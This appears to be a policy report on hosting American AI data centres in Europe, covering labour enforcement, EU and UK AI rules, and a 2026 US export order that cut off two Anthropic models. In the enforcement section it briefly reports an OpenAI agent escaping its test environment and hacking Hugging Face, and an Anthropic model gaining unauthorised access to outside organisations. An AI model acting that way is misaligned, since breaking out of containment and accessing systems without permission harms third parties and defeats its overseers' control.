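Under Swedish law, building workers who are not paid can claim their wages from the contractor that hired their employer, and then from the main contractor. EU law requires something similar for posted building workers, although member states can choose other remedies. The Swedish rule stops at the main contractor, so Collen might have had to pay if Benbau had gone bankrupt, but Microsoft would not have.

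Workers can use this right only if they know about it. Agnes Lansrot, SAC's general secretary, says that many of the larger Swedish unions do not organise migrants or offer information in several languages.

### Weaker laws or poor enforcement?

Sweden has no statutory minimum wage, and the law limits overtime without requiring a higher rate for it. Collective agreements fill these gaps. Government inspectors check safety and working hours but leave pay to the unions, so when a union cannot get onto a site, hardly anyone checks the wages. This weakness is older than the Microsoft project, and nothing in the Gävle case suggests that Sweden changed its labour law to attract the company.

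Swedish unions had also lost some of their power before the AI boom. In 2004 they blockaded Laval, a Latvian company building a school with posted workers. The EU's highest court ruled against the blockade, and a Swedish court later ordered the unions to pay 550,000 kronor in damages and about 2 million in legal costs, Eurofound reports. In 2019, after a long dispute at the port of Gothenburg, Sweden restricted strikes against employers that already have a collective agreement. Benbau had no such agreement, which left its workers unprotected but also made it easier for SAC to strike.

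Elsewhere too, the complaints are mainly about enforcement. Joop's *Grote misstanden bij bouw datacenters* reports that European unions, including the Dutch federation FNV, say technology companies systematically ignore collective agreements and local labour law. It adds that working weeks of 60 to 80 hours are quite normal. Unions in seven countries described trouble getting onto sites, and a Danish representative called some "more closed than a state prison". There are also few inspectors for the number of workers. The European Labour Authority's *792 workers and 96 construction companies inspected across the EU* describes eight inspections in one October week, which together reached fewer than half as many workers as a single large data-centre site can employ.

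Tight schedules probably make this worse. Dumitrescu's decision to save 15 minutes is a clear example, and he says people had lost their jobs for refusing such requests. But other large construction projects have deadlines too. In late October another Romanian worker died in a fall at the site of Stegra's steelworks in northern Sweden.

Johan Danielsson, a Swedish Social Democrat who leads the European Parliament's work on subcontracting chains, blames American companies for bringing anti-union business models with them. The Gävle project partly supports his claim, though the firms that dealt with the workers there were mostly Irish. A government eager for investment might also hesitate to send inspectors. Nobody has produced a document showing that Sweden did, and the Work Environment Authority's 50 cases suggest it didn't, at least on safety.

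### The due diligence directive

American pressure is much better documented in the case of the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024. The directive required large companies, including foreign ones with enough turnover in the EU, to look for human-rights abuses and environmental damage in their own operations and among their suppliers, and to prevent or stop them. At Gävle, Microsoft would probably have had to examine the pay and housing of workers employed by firms it had not hired directly.

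The EU cut the directive back before any company had to obey it:

| | 2024 version | Version adopted in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450m turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5bn turnover |
| Foreign companies covered | Over €450m turnover in the EU | Over €1.5bn turnover in the EU |
| Climate plan | Required | Dropped |
| Victims' claims for damages | Common EU rules | National law |
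| Upper limit on fines | At least 5% of world turnover | 3% of world turnover |
| First companies must comply | July 2027 | July 2029 |

ExxonMobil was the most outspoken American company. Its chief executive, Darren Woods, said in November 2025 that it could not continue to do business in the EU unless the law changed substantially. A month earlier, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, and Qatar's energy minister, Saad al-Kaabi, had asked European leaders in an open letter to repeal the directive or remove its most burdensome parts, warning that the directive endangered Europe's gas supply. In its joint statement with Washington in August 2025, the EU had promised to reconsider two of the provisions it eventually dropped, the climate plans and the common rules on damages.

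Many European companies wanted the same or more. In October 2025 the heads of Siemens and TotalEnergies wrote to President Macron and Chancellor Merz on behalf of 46 companies, asking them to have the directive abolished. Macron and Merz had each called for its abolition in May. The Commission had proposed cuts to the directive in February, six months before the joint statement, as part of a drive to make European business more competitive.

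This is a documented case of the EU weakening a rule after an American company said it might leave, which is what critics of hosting American data centres expect. But the company sold oil, gas and chemicals, and the letter was about gas. Data centres were not the main reason for the cuts, which had so much European support that the EU would probably have made most of them without American pressure.

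The higher thresholds do not affect the largest American technology companies, which earn far more than €1.5 billion a year in the EU. Losing the common rules on damages could matter more to building workers. Someone hurt on a European site who wants to sue the client for failing to check its contractors will have to rely on national law, which varies by country.

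## AI regulation: copyright in Britain and the AI Act in Brussels

American pressure on the due diligence directive came mainly from the gas trade. AI rules are a better test of whether governments are lenient with the AI companies they hope to attract, because those companies have to obey them. Britain has repeatedly delayed an AI bill, and the EU has postponed part of its AI Act. Both wanted more data centres at the time, but that doesn't show that they delayed the rules for that reason.

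### Telling restraint from other causes

Governments drop or weaken rules in several ways, and each leaves different evidence behind.

| What happens | Example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal pre-emption: one law displaces another | An EU regulation stops member states from adding their own AI rules | The text of the two laws |
| Explicit bargain: someone offers or threatens something in exchange for a change | A company promises a data centre if ministers relax a rule | The agreement itself, or an offer or threat that the change closely follows |
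| Anticipatory restraint: officials hold back for fear of losing investment | A minister shelves a bill before any company objects | Internal advice or testimony that gives investment as the reason |
| Change for other reasons | Ministers delay a rule because firms lack the technical standards to follow it | Plans older than the investment, or the same demand from people with no interest in data centres |

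Internal government advice rarely becomes public, so whether a government has held back from regulating for fear of losing data centres usually has to be inferred from comparisons. A government with that fear should hold back most on the rules that would burden the data centres' tenants most, and it should hold back more than similar countries that don't want data centres. The rules it relaxes should also be ones that a company can avoid by building elsewhere, because relaxing a rule that applies wherever the servers are gives the company no reason to choose one country over another.

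### Training AI on copyrighted works in Britain

Training a frontier model involves copying billions of texts and images, many of them under copyright. In Britain a company needs the copyright owners' permission to make these copies, because the existing exception for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections) covers only non-commercial research.

In December 2024 the UK government consulted on four options for copyright and AI, which its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out. It could leave the law alone, require licences in all cases, let developers mine any work without permission, or let them mine works whose owners had not opted out. It preferred the last option, which resembles EU law and would have come with transparency rules.

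OpenAI wanted the broad exception, while Google asked for an amended version of the opt-out, according to Press Gazette. OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Response* (2025) credited the American approach with keeping the United States ahead in technology. In its summary, the company also linked copyright to data centres. It argued, without making a threat, that British rules had to compete with those of other countries "vying for AI investment, infrastructure and talent".

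Musicians including Elton John and Dua Lipa led a campaign against the government's opt-out plan. The consultation drew 11,520 responses, mostly from the creative industries and many of them based on template letters, and most respondents rejected the opt-out. Some AI developers disliked it too, because they thought other countries would still be more permissive. On 18 March 2026 the government said it no longer preferred the opt-out and would not change the law until it was confident that a reform would work. It also admitted it did not know how much AI investment a reform would bring.

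The law has therefore not changed. Developers do not have to disclose what they trained on. Phelan petitioned for such a duty in *Protect creators' rights*, but the government offered a review of best practice instead. By October it was unclear even which minister was responsible, and Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, asked about this in the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026). She also asked when a consultation on digital replicas, planned for the summer, would begin.

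These events are evidence against anticipatory restraint. The government proposed a copyright exception to attract developers, then dropped it when creators objected. Three weeks later OpenAI paused Stargate UK, partly blaming regulation, and ministers still did not revive the exception. Bill McCluggage, a former government technology official, suggested in Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* that the pause might be a way to press for clearer policy. If so, the pause had achieved little by the autumn. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones called the complaint about regulation "laughable", since the rest of Europe has similar copyright problems.

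The details of the March report give some evidence of restraint by the UK government. It says any new enforcement measures must be proportionate, so that Britain "is able to access the latest technology and innovation", and it wants transparency rules to avoid disproportionate effects on AI development and deployment. Officials were evidently worried that strict rules could disadvantage the country, but they were concerned with AI products and development in general, and data centres were at most a part of that concern.

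### Would a British data centre bring OpenAI under British copyright law?

The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) argues that a data centre "creates legal jurisdiction", so OpenAI could face liability in Britain that it avoids in the United States. This is true of a site used for training, because copyright is territorial and British law covers copying that takes place in Britain. Developers avoid it by training abroad. The think tank Onward points out that none of the best-known language models is trained in Britain, and that even London-based Stability AI says it trains entirely outside the country.

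OpenAI planned to use Stargate UK to run models it had already trained. The photo agency Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI shows how little British law can do about training abroad. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) recounts that Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that any had happened in Britain.

Getty also argued that the finished model was an infringing copy. The High Court rejected this in 2025 because the model did not store the images, and Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, bringing a model trained abroad onto British servers could become a legal risk, and The Next Web's argument would be much stronger. Until then, copyright gives companies a good reason to train models outside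 Britain but little reason to avoid running them there.

### The AI bill that keeps slipping

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Ministers planned a short bill that would have made those companies hand over models for testing by what is now the AI Security Institute, a government body. In June 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration and partly because they feared regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

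That is almost by definition anticipatory restraint, and it is the best British evidence of the practice. But the evidence comes from a newspaper's account, not the government's own records, and it mixes fear of losing companies with fear of annoying Washington. Ministers also said they wanted a broader bill covering copyright, which tied AI legislation to a dispute they could not settle. In April 2026 the Conservative peer Chris Holmes complained to Computer Weekly that the government seemed not to intend to include an AI bill in its programme for the next session of Parliament.

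Two parliamentary committees then called for legislation. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended an AI bill and a new regulator, and observed that the government had focused on the benefits of AI for growth. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the law. For example, Britain cannot require developers to provide models for testing or report dangerous incidents, and it cannot stop a model's release. The AI Security Institute relies on companies' voluntary cooperation.

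According to Breese, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended the delay by saying that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already. Narayan said the country lacked the electricity and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, replied that this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed work risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban.

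The argument that a shortage of data centres makes a bill unnecessary also conflicts with the government's other plans. DSIT is aiming for 6 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2030, so by that reasoning the government should start drafting a bill. In a letter a few days earlier, Narayan (2026) had been more cautious, writing that the government was still considering the full range of interventions.

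On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave the clearest account so far of the government's position. He wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact", under which humans would keep control of AI, developers would disclose risks and incidents, independent experts would check developers' work, and AI would serve the public good. Asked about a bill, he indicated that international principles should come first. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the target for agreement is the G20 summit in November 2027, and the government has no timetable for a bill.

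There is a reasonable case for this order. American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction develop most of the leading models, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes. Fear of upsetting the companies is also a less convincing explanation than it was in 2025. Burnham told MPs that some people in the AI companies had said intervention was needed, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

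The US government is a bigger obstacle. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that in September President Trump told the United Nations he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", hours before Burnham called there for global standards. An agreement that needs Trump's consent may never come, so waiting for it could delay a British law indefinitely. Burnham did accept that some safeguards might have to start before the summit.

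The government is also adding a rule for data centres themselves. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, confirms that ministers will pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which brings data centres under security rules, requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours and raises fines. A company could avoid these duties by building in another country, so a government afraid of losing data centres would be expected to hold back on such a rule. But compliance probably costs little compared with the chips, so the bill is fairly weak evidence that the government will regulate even when it risks losing data centres.

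### What the AI Act requires, and what the EU postponed

One of the two relevant sets of rules in the EU's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

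The other set of duties covers "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants, grading exams, deciding who gets credit, or controlling machinery and medical devices. Most of these duties fall on the company that builds the system for that use. If a German software firm uses Claude to rank job applicants, it has to show that its product is accurate and that a person can overrule it. Anthropic mainly has to give the firm information about the model.

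The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 according to The National Law Review, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The rules for listed uses such as recruitment now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The duties for the most powerful models stayed in place.

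The Commission's main argument for the delay was that the European standards bodies had missed their 2025 deadline for the technical standards. A firm that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the law. Without one, each manufacturer has to work out what "appropriate" human oversight means for a scanner or a lift, and may have to redo the work later. The Commission first proposed that the duties start once the standards were ready, with the postponed dates as the final deadline.

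European industry also wanted a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause that would also have covered general-purpose models. The Commission publicly refused the next day. In September Mario Draghi, whose 2024 report on European competitiveness had shaped the Commission's programme, called for the high-risk rules to be paused. The Commission proposed the narrower postponement in November.

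American officials had been complaining since at least February 2025, when Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit that the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening rules on its technology companies. This pressure may have made the Commission more willing to compromise, but it explains the result less well than the European demands do. The EU refused to pause the rules for general-purpose models, which would have helped American AI companies most, but agreed to pause rules that mattered more to banks, employers and manufacturers.

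The wish for data centres was part of the same change of policy. *Europe's AI U-turn raises doubts, hopes* (Struta, 2025) describes how the Commission announced a plan to triple data-centre capacity in April 2025 while it was looking for ways to simplify its rules. Kilian Gross, the head of its AI policy unit, was already open to "targeted changes" to the Act. Postponing the Act's requirements for recruitment software was probably not meant to attract a data centre from OpenAI. Most likely, the two policies had a common cause, since officials who worried that Europe was falling behind wanted both more compute and fewer rules.

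### Chips and digital rules in the EU-US joint statement

An explicit bargain between the EU and the US government would be easier to prove, and the joint statement of August 2025 comes close to one. In return for a ceiling on most American tariffs, the EU made several promises, including two about technology.

The EU said it "intends to purchase at least $40 billion worth" of American AI chips for its computing centres. At the price assumed for Loughton, that would buy about 600,000 chips, which would need at least 800 megawatts of power. The five AI gigafactories in the EU's original plan would have somewhat fewer, at about 100,000 chips each by Struta's estimate. The EU also planned to match American security requirements, to keep the technology from reaching countries such as China, and Washington would then try to make the exports easier. In the statement, the EU explicitly accepts rules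 in exchange for compute, but these rules protect chips from leaking abroad and do not concern the safety of AI models.

Both sides agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" but did not define "unjustified", so each government could interpret the promise as it liked. The EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which telecoms companies had wanted to charge large users of their networks such as Netflix and Google. Both sides also ruled out customs duties on electronic transmissions. The statement does not mention the AI Act, and it cannot override the Act because it is not a binding treaty.

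Four days later Trump threatened new tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. He also threatened to restrict their access to American chips. The Commission answered that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate its own market. In September, after the EU fined Google €2.95 billion in a competition case, Trump threatened a trade investigation. In December the US trade representative warned of fees or restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral, SAP and Siemens as possible targets.

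Most of these threats were about digital taxes, online platforms and competition law. The threat to withhold chips matters most for hosting, because every European data centre needs them. The threat would still work if American companies built no more sites in Europe, since European operators buy the same chips. But a larger European buildout would give Washington more to withhold, which could make the EU more cautious about its digital rules even if no AI company asked for anything.

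### The first enforcement cases

The Commission has nevertheless begun to enforce the part of the Act that applies to frontier AI companies. Its AI Office gained powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as planned, and can seek fines of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales.

The first cases concern AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps). In the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies supplied documents voluntarily. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in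 January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The Commission's requests for information are good evidence that Brussels is not restraining itself pre-emptively. The EU wants more data centres, yet after a year of tariff threats it is pursuing two of the companies most likely to fill them. A fine would be stronger evidence, because requests for information place little burden on a company. The Commission may also lose on the law. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and some lawyers think this covers both incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the Commission drops the cases, the exemption would be a simpler explanation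 than fear of losing investment.

### A model trained in Texas and run in Norway

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The article that defines the Act's scope does not mention servers.

Suppose an American company trains a model in Texas, copies it to a data centre in Narvik and sells access to customers in Germany. The German sales alone bring the company under the AI Act, so it does not matter that Norway is outside the EU and adopts most single-market law through the European Economic Area agreement. The company would have the same duties and risk the same fines if it closed the Narvik site and served those customers from Texas.

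If the company instead used the Narvik data centre only for customers in Brazil, the EU's rules for general-purpose models would probably not apply, even if the site were across the border in Sweden. Norwegian rules on electricity, construction and waste heat would apply to the Narvik site wherever its customers were, because they concern the building.

Training in Texas does not avoid the Act's copyright duty either. The Act's introductory text says that a developer selling in the EU should have a copyright policy wherever the training took place, so that nobody gains an advantage from laxer rules abroad. British copyright law has no equivalent, and so the two systems give different answers:

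| Trained in | Runs in | Customers in | EU rules for general-purpose models | British copyright law covers the training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Norway | Germany | Yes | No |
| Texas | Texas | Germany | Yes | No |
| Texas | Norway or Sweden | Brazil only | Probably not | No |
| England | Texas | Germany | Yes | Yes |
| England | England | Brazil only | No | Yes |

A company therefore cannot escape the AI Act by refusing to build in Europe. It would have to stop selling there. In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply, but he withdrew the remark within days. Weakening the Act would make European customers more profitable to serve wherever a company's servers are, so it would give the company hardly any extra reason to put them in Europe.

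Officials could still hold back by mistake if they think a reputation for strict rules drives investors away. A company could also refuse to build as a punishment, even though building would not change its legal duties. But a company short of compute would harm itself by refusing, so a government that understood the law could probably ignore the threat. British copyright is different because a company can avoid it by training elsewhere. If Britain wanted to host training, it would have to choose between protecting creators and attracting data centres.

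### More to inspect and more to withhold

Hosting could also strengthen regulators. The AI Office can already demand documents and test a model through its programming interface, wherever the servers are. A local site would let inspectors do things that are hard to do from a distance, such as counting the chips, examining how well the operator guards the model's weights, and securing computer logs after an incident before anyone deleted them. Inspecting the hardware would reveal little about how the model behaves. The exemption for research would also still apply, because it depends on what the company is doing rather than where the site is.

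A host government can also withhold things the company needs, such as permission to expand or a larger grid connection. This adds rather little for the EU, which can already fine a company on its worldwide sales and restrict its access to a market of 450 million people. Britain has more to gain because it has a smaller market and no AI law. Parliament could require anyone who runs a frontier model in a British data centre to let the AI Security Institute test it. The institute would then no longer depend on companies' goodwill, which has limits. Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence about its safety work.

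But a company could avoid a duty of that kind by serving British customers from Ireland or Virginia, and most of them would never notice the delay. Parliament could instead apply the duty to every frontier model sold in Britain, as the EU does, but then it would not need the data centre to be in Britain. Ministers who want the investment would also have a reason not to propose a rule that applies only to models on British servers, because it would give companies a reason to move those models abroad.

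## The export order of June 2026: does hosting secure access?

Europe can set rules for an American AI company only while that company serves Europeans. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, and within hours nobody could use them. This is the only real cut-off so far that can test the claim that hosting American companies protects a country's access.

### What happened in June

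Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, came out on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix security flaws.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Officials feared that foreign military intelligence services could misuse the models. Anthropic thought the evidence was far too thin to justify a recall, but it complied. It could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models, such as Claude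 Opus 4.8, stayed available.

| Date | Event | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Release | The public | Selected organisations |
| 12 June | Order and shutdown | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Partial restoration | No customers | Listed American organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the order | No customers yet | Listed American organisations |
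| 1 July | General return | The public | Listed organisations, with more to follow |

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter of 26 June lifted the requirement for "entities identified in Annex A" and their foreign employees. A French engineer at an American company listed in the annex could therefore use Mythos 5 again before the French government could.

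Bove (2026) reports that Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* reports that, in return, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and to give the US government more early access to new models. The known conditions concern the company's relations with Washington, and none concerns Europe.

### The legal instrument

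The order was an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. Such letters take effect at once, without public consultation. According to Just Security, Commerce has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never used one for an AI model before this. In this letter, Commerce threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

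The letter relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the use of these powers against all foreigners as unprecedented.

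The law probably does not extend that far. Someone who uses Fable sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, but never receives the model itself. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would probably have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a chat with a model as a release of its technology.

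Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but Anthropic itself did not. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never settle the question. The department has not conceded the point. According to S&P Global, the official in charge of export controls told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

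### The reaction in Europe

The European Commission warned that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technological sovereignty, said Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026)). Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in France's 2027 presidential election, called the order a "wake-up call". Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. None of them seems to have threatened the United States.

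Some of the alarm was exaggerated. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the British MP Al Carns as saying that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. They had lost it, but it had been available for only three days, so hardly any hospital can have depended on it. Most users could also go back to Opus 4.8. Losing Mythos 5 was probably worse, because the organisations that had it were using it to defend computer networks. Axios describes allies whose cyber capabilities suffered.

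People worried mainly about what the order implied for future orders. Britain lost access on the same evening as everyone else, although its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release and the country belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chips and AI.

### Would servers in Narvik or Paris have helped?

Suppose Anthropic had been running Fable 5 at Narvik, on Nscale's Nvidia chips, for customers across Europe. The location, operator, supplier and governing law could each have affected whether those customers kept access.

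The location of the data centre would have made no difference. The letter covered sending the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as News Times (2026) quotes it from Bloomberg. It applied to exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a single country. A customer in Oslo would have been a foreign person whether the server was in Narvik or Texas.

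The operator, Nscale, is British and the letter was not addressed to it, so it could have kept the chips running. But the tenant controls the model, and Anthropic would have faced criminal penalties for letting Norwegians use it. A Norwegian subsidiary would not have avoided this, because the American rules also treat companies registered abroad as foreign persons. At a site in Paris, Anthropic's own French engineers would have had to stop working on the model.

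The American chip supplier would have had no role. The order covered two models, so the chips could have kept running Opus 4.8 for the same customers.

Norwegian law covers the building, but nothing in it obliges a company to keep selling a particular model. A host country could pass a law that does. The EU has had a similar law since 1996, a "blocking statute" that forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, at first mainly against Cuba and later also against Iran. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, large European companies such as Total pulled out of Iran anyway, because they had more to lose in the United States. With such a law in place, Anthropic would have had even less choice than they did, because its headquarters, most of its staff and most of its computers are in the United States.

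Norway could have seized the machines as a last resort, though no government would do this over a model that had been on sale for three days. It would then have needed readable weights and the software to run them, and Anthropic could probably have locked or deleted both from California. Even if the seizure had worked, the model would have received no further updates, and other American companies would have been more reluctant to build in Norway.

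Hosting might even have strengthened Washington's legal case. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) argues that export law applies most clearly to a model's weights, because they are the technology itself. When Fable runs in Texas, Norwegians can use it without its weights leaving the United States. To run it in Narvik, Anthropic has to send the weights to Norway. A court could therefore strike down the ban on remote use but leave a ban on exporting weights in place. Europeans could then use Fable from Texas but not from Narvik. A copy sent to Norway before the order would have been exported lawfully, but each new version would need a licence.

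The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, reached much the same conclusion within weeks. Its *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) says that hosting on French soil may help in negotiations with Washington but would not be enough to prevent a cut-off.

### Political cost, leverage and resistance

Supporters of hosting can accept all this because their argument depends more on Washington's incentives than on law. Grimm assumes that Washington would hesitate to cut Europe off if doing so disrupted several American companies.

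The June order casts doubt on that premise, because it disrupted an American company far more than the loss of any European site would have. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and a recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, but the government still issued the order. On the Carnegie figures, a full 100-megawatt site would lose about $120 million if it had no income for 18 days. The actual loss would have been much smaller, since the site could have switched to Opus 4.8.

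The order also treated countries that host American data centres the same as those that don't. Ireland has many and got no exemption. Fable went offline on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, all of which have data centres in Europe, though it is unclear whether any of those sites ran Fable. This is evidence against the idea that hosting secures access, but it isn't decisive, because Ireland's sites mostly do ordinary cloud computing, no country had a contract that promised access, and Anthropic had only a few hours to lobby for anyone.

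Harm to American interests does seem to have helped end the order. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Commerce to lift it, and Rozenshtein thought that a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. But much of that pressure came from Americans, who had also lost the models and may not lose them next time. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider checking their users' nationality. Once AI companies can do this reliably, Washington can cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans. European data centres would then be one of the few reasons a cut-off would still hurt American business. But they might also make a cut-off easier, because a company can switch off a site that serves only Europeans without affecting its service at home.

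The argument that hosting gives Europe something to withhold is weaker. If Norway had cut the power to Anthropic's servers in June, it would have punished the one party trying to restore access. The threat would have to hurt the US government, and by Leicht's threshold no single European country has enough compute for that. There would also have been no time to use the threat, because Anthropic shut the models down the same evening. It could only have worked as a deterrent that Washington already took seriously.

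Grimm's "escape valve" for a company that wants to resist its own government assumes the company can disobey. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court and said publicly that the order was wrong, but it still complied within hours. Servers in Norway would not have protected its managers in San Francisco from prosecution. Such servers could matter to a company trying to move abroad for good, but it would first have to get its staff and model weights out, and the June letter covered both.

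Hosting may still help with milder problems. If compute runs short and American companies serve their home customers first, a country with local capacity and a contract is better off than one without them. Leicht recommends such deals mainly as protection against this kind of commercial discrimination.

### Who operates the data centres

Washington did not need any data-centre operator's help in June, because it could give orders to the model's developer. If the developer were European, the operator would be the next company to look at. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how many data centres outside the United States have American operators.

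They searched for projects in 193 countries in 2024. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each country, which was whether the country had any "sovereign compute projects", and then checked the underlying articles, announcements and reports by hand. Where the tool found nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided the cloud service, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. Few projects disclosed their computing power, so they used investment as a stand-in for size.

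| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| From the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects but accounted for about half of the investment (48 percent), because their projects were larger. That figure is rough because more than a third of the money went to projects with no known operator. The true share could range from 48 percent, if none of those operators is American, to 84 percent, if all of them are. Among projects with a known operator, American companies accounted for 75 percent of the investment.

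The sample has other weaknesses. Public information on China is scarce, and some of the projects may never open. Because the search was for "sovereign" projects, the sample may include too many government-backed projects and too few ordinary commercial ones, which would probably make the American share look too low. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before Stargate Norway, the French pledges and most of the plans that European governments now cite. The figures cover the whole world outside the United States, so they do not give a share for Europe.

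Richardson and colleagues estimate that the US government could claim jurisdiction over about 76 percent of the world's compute. They add the 54 percent that one market-research firm places in the United States to 48 percent of the remainder. Their estimate for AI data centres is 80 percent. Epoch AI's newer figures place 72 percent of AI compute in the United States and 10 percent in China. If American companies operate 56 percent of the rest and nothing in China, the total is similar, at about 82 percent.

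A government can claim jurisdiction without having control, as Richardson and colleagues point out. The host country has a claim too, and the outcome depends on which government the operator fears more.

### Data and email: two earlier disputes

Microsoft has been in that position twice. In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for a customer's emails stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused, arguing that an American warrant did not reach Ireland, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. In March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress settled the matter by passing the CLOUD Act, which also covers data stored abroad.

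Under the Act, officials need a warrant or another legal order for a specific investigation to access European servers, and the provider can challenge it. American companies therefore describe the risk to European customers as small. European critics answer that, however small, the risk is outside the control of European courts.

In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, the head of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, to guarantee under oath that the company would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without France's agreement. Carniaux said he could not, but added that it had never happened. Microsoft had promised to keep European customers' data in Europe, but Carniaux accepted that storing the data there did not settle who could obtain it.

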